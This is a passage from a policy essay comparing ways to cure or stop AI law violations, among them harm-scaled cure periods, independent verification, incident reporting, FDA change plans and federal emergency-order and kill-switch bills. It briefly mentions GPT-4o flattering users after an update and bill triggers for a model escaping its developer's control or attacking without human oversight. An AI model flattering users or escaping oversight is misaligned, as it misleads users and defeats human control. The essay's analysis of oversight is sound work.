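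A mistaken letter could take a lawful product offline before any judge has seen the evidence. Such a law would need the safeguards that courts expect of other emergency orders, including a prompt hearing. It should also set a deadline for the regulator to approve the company's return, because otherwise an overworked office could keep a repaired product offline just by not answering. Stopping some products can also cause harm. If a hospital's scheduling software discriminates against some patients, switching it off overnight could delay everyone's treatment.

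### Let the attorney general choose, from a list of factors

A law that makes cure discretionary can list factors for the attorney general to consider. Connecticut's privacy law has had such a list since its mandatory cure right ended in January 2025. The factors include the number of violations, the company's size and complexity, how likely the public is to be injured, the safety of people or property, and whether a human or technical error probably caused the violation.

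A list for AI could also include whether the company can reverse the harm, whether it has already stopped the conduct, and whether it reported the problem itself. These factors would usually favour the employer with the missing notice and count against the maker of the image tool. Colorado's exceptions for knowing and repeated violations could go on the same list, so that a company's record would matter without automatically deciding the case.

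Companies would object that a list of factors doesn't tell them in advance whether they'll get a chance to cure. Two attorneys general could weigh the same factors differently, and one of them might be running for higher office or dislike the company. Publishing the reasons for each refusal would help, since a company could then compare its treatment with its competitors'. But fuller explanations would take more of the office's time.

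### Scale the cure period to the rate of harm

A legislature could instead fix how much further harm it will tolerate after a notice and calculate the time from that. Let B be the number of people whom the violation may still affect, and r the number it affects per day:

cure period = B ÷ r days, up to a maximum of 60

If B is 1,200, the formula gives these results:

| People affected per day | Cure period |
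|---|---|
| 20 | 60 days |
| 100 | 12 days |
| 1,200 | 1 day |
| 200,000 | About 9 minutes |

The image tool would in effect get no cure period, while the hiring system would get all 60 days. This rule has the advantage of treating fast and slow harm differently without leaving the choice to an official.

The formula would be hard to apply because the regulator rarely knows r when it sends the notice. The company may know, but it would gain time by giving a low estimate. The formula also ignores how bad each harm is. A company whose app made sexual images of five children a day would get 60 days, the same as a landlord who forgot to send five letters a day. A workable version would need a separate rule for severe harm, and it would then be simpler to use a few fixed categories, such as no cure period, seven days and 60 days.

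### Independent proof and penalties for relapse

Texas accepts a company's own documented statement that it has cured a violation. A stronger law would have someone else test the fix. The FRONTIER Act, Representative Lori Trahan's bill on the most advanced AI models, shows how this could work. Its July version would make the largest developers hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess how they manage catastrophic risks (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

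The text of the July bill, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), sets out what happens when the organization recommends a correction:

1. Within 14 days, the developer describes in writing what it has done or intends to do.
2. Within seven more days, the organization gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
3. Within 30 days of the original assessment, the developer sends the opinion to the Commerce Department.

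If new information shows that an earlier assessment no longer holds, the developer has only seven days to reply. The department can also order an extra assessment at any time to check whether a correction worked. A state could copy these steps for a cure notice and still finish well within 60 days.

One weakness is that the opinion can cover actions the developer only intends to take. Waymo's school bus update would probably have looked adequate in a written plan. To confirm a cure, the tester should examine the version customers are using, and test again after the next model update.

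The penalty for a first violation could work like a suspended sentence. The company would admit the violation and owe the penalty, but would pay it only if the same problem returned within a year. It would then pay the penalties for both violations and get no second cure period, much as Nasdaq denies a second cure period to some companies that fall out of compliance again within a year.

Independent testing is expensive, and it would be a waste of money for a small company that is only missing a notice. The developer also chooses and hires the tester, and testers who want repeat business may be reluctant to fail a client. The July bill requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to report every year on whether the testers are independent of the AI industry. The bill also protects testers from almost all lawsuits if a catastrophe follows, which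 may attract more testers but gives them one less reason to be careful.

### Deadlines that start without a regulator

All the options so far begin with a regulator's notice. Under the Take It Down Act, a federal law from May 2025, the deadline begins with a victim's report. Once a person reports that someone published an intimate image of them without consent, the platform has 48 hours to remove it and must make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Act covers AI-made fakes as well as real photographs.

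Platforms had a year to set up a removal process, and the FTC has been able to enforce the 48-hour rule since May 19, 2026. The Act gives platforms no extra time to cure a missed deadline. The FTC can seek a civil penalty of more than $50,000 per violation.

The rule would have helped only some of Grok's victims, even if it had applied in January. It covers nudity and sexual acts, so many pictures of women in bikinis would fall outside it. A victim also has to find the image before she can report it, and X could have complied by deleting the reported pictures while Grok kept making new ones. The Act would usefully supplement a power to stop the tool, but it is too limited to replace one.

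The Act's main risk is that platforms will remove lawful images. It protects a platform that removes an image in good faith, even if the image turns out to be legal, but a platform that wrongly keeps one up may have to pay. Platforms have only 48 hours to check, so many will delete images without knowing whether they are lawful.

Incident-reporting laws set deadlines that begin when the company itself discovers a problem. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Starting January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours.

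The July FRONTIER bill also set a 72-hour limit, with 24 hours to tell law enforcement about an imminent danger to life. An earlier draft had allowed 15 days, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. Trahan had released that draft, the Great American AI Act, with the Republican Jay Obernolte, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The essay also points out that three of the bill's four triggers don't require any harm. For example, a developer would have to report a stolen model before anyone had misused it.

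The difference between 72 hours and 15 days matters for harms like those from the flattering GPT-4o update. OpenAI concluded on April 27, 2025 that the model was not behaving as it should. A 72-hour deadline starting that day would have ended on April 30, about a day after the rollback finished, while a 15-day deadline would have ended on May 12.

But none of these laws would have required a report about GPT-4o's flattery, the image tool or the hiring system, because they concern catastrophic risks such as mass-casualty weapons and loss of control over a model. A state could also require developers to report less catastrophic failures, for example any that has harmed more than 1,000 people, within 72 hours. Under the July bill, the reporting period starts once the developer has enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that an incident occurred. A developer that avoids looking for problems may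 therefore never have to report any, unless the law also requires it to monitor its product.

### Approve changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles frequent updates differently. A company that makes an AI medical device can submit a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will test each one, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. The FDA can also require the company to notify it if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan.

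Suppose a company sells software that detects strokes on brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners if the software still finds at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans. The company could release an update the same day it passed this test. If the company wanted the software to detect tumours too, it would need to go back to the FDA.

An AI law could use such plans to speed up cures. A developer would specify in advance which measurements should trigger a rollback, which earlier version it would return to and who could order the change. It would also rehearse the rollback to avoid a failed first attempt like Knight Capital's. A plan for hiring software could require a bias test after every retraining. A plan for an image tool could treat editing photographs of strangers as a new use that needs approval before launch.

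This approach depends on a regulator that already approves the product, and neither Texas nor Colorado has one for chatbots. It also works best when a product has one purpose and a clear measure of success. Nobody can list every way a general-purpose chatbot might change, and a plan protects only against the problems its writers foresaw. For example, a plan built on OpenAI's own tests would probably have allowed the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users.

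### The blocking powers proposed in Congress

Congress had three major bills on advanced AI before it in early December 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, though the July version of one of them, the FRONTIER Act, would have stopped states from imposing their own rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports.

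The July version also contains a detailed emergency procedure:

1. The Secretary of Commerce makes a preliminary determination that a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The developer gets notice and a chance to cure, unless the danger is too close to allow it.
2. The Secretary can then issue a provisional order, which takes effect on delivery and expires after 45 days.
3. A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons. It expires after 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a fresh finding.
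4. The developer can request a fast hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to a federal court in Washington.
5. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets the conditions stated in it or the risk has passed.

Of the proposals, this comes closest to combining notice-and-cure with an immediate stop. The order must describe any correction that would remove the risk, so the company learns how to cure the problem when it is told to stop, and can shorten the stop by curing it. The Secretary can issue the order without first identifying a correction, so the lack of a known cure can't prevent an emergency stop.

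The procedure would also have prevented some of the faults of the June order against Anthropic. Commerce could have restricted only certain users or uses of Fable 5, such as security-related requests. It would also have had to state its reasons and the conditions for lifting the order. The bill would make this procedure the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but officials might still try to use export controls by giving a different reason.

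A critic could fairly object that the Secretary of Commerce, a political appointee, would still make the decision. The Secretary must consult the department's new AI security official but can overrule that person. A provisional order could last 45 days based only on a preliminary determination, more than twice as long as the June shutdown.

The trigger is narrow. The danger must involve at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction or a cyberweapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. Even a very large number of sexualized pictures would not qualify.

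Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3, would instead require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Independent verification organizations would test the model. The developer would have a strong reason to correct problems, since it couldn't sell the model until it had approval. Approval doesn't help much if a later change to the model's instructions or a new feature causes the harm, unless the law counts those changes as new releases.

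The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The sponsors also want emergency power over models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", along with due process for developers, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

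Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three but criticize its timing. The emergency power would start almost immediately, while most other measures would take 18 months. A developer releasing a model every two months could release about nine in that time.

All of these powers work only if a developer can stop its model. An earlier bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The bill would give the emergency power to the Department of Homeland Security.

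### Testing the options on the three cases

| Option | Missing notice | Image tool | Biased hiring system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cure for paperwork only | Company gets 60 days | State can sue at once | State can sue at once |
| Cure delays penalties only | Company fixes it and pays nothing | Court order possible within days | Court order possible once the state has proof of bias |
| Stop first, cure afterwards | Excessive | Tool goes off within a day | Works if staff can review applications by hand |
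| Discretionary cure with factors | Attorney general would probably grant it | Attorney general would probably refuse it | Could go either way |
| Cure period scaled to harm | Up to 60 days | About 9 minutes | 60 days |
| Independent proof, relapse penalties | Unnecessary; anyone can read the notice | Could find routes that the fix missed | Very useful, because outsiders can't see the bias |
| 48-hour removal | No effect | Removes reported images but doesn't stop new ones | No effect |
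| Incident reports, if widened | Little effect | Early warning | Helps once the company finds the bias |
| Changes approved in advance | Unnecessary | Could catch the feature before launch | Requires a bias test after each retraining |
| Emergency order in July FRONTIER bill | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |

A law could easily combine the first two options by barring lawsuits over paperwork for 60 days and delaying only penalties for everything else. The state would have to wait to sue over the missing notice, which is suitably lenient, but could go to court over the image tool on the first day. An attorney general who wanted to stop a harm faster than a court could would still need something like the 24-hour rule.

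The hiring system is the hardest case for all these options, because most of its harm happens before anyone notices the bias. Independent testing before a company starts using such software, and regularly afterwards, would probably help more than any change to the cure period.

### Staff and detection

No cure rule helps a regulator notice violations sooner. Colorado's budget for its AI law is based on 0.4 of a full-time employee, or about 100 working days a year. If each case takes 20 days to investigate and confirm, the office can handle five a year. Even if the legislature abolished the cure period, a sixth company that broke the law that year would face little risk of enforcement.

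Some detection takes little work, such as trying prohibited requests on the most popular chatbots every week. Detecting biased decisions takes more, because the regulator needs records of who applied and whom the software rejected. Colorado could ask companies to submit those records every year, but it would need people to review them.

Fees could pay for some of this work. The July FRONTIER bill would make large developers register with the Commerce Department, name three contacts, and pay fees that cover the cost of the register. A state could charge similar fees to fund its own testers. The contact list would also save time in an emergency, because an official who found a dangerous fault outside office hours would know whom to call.
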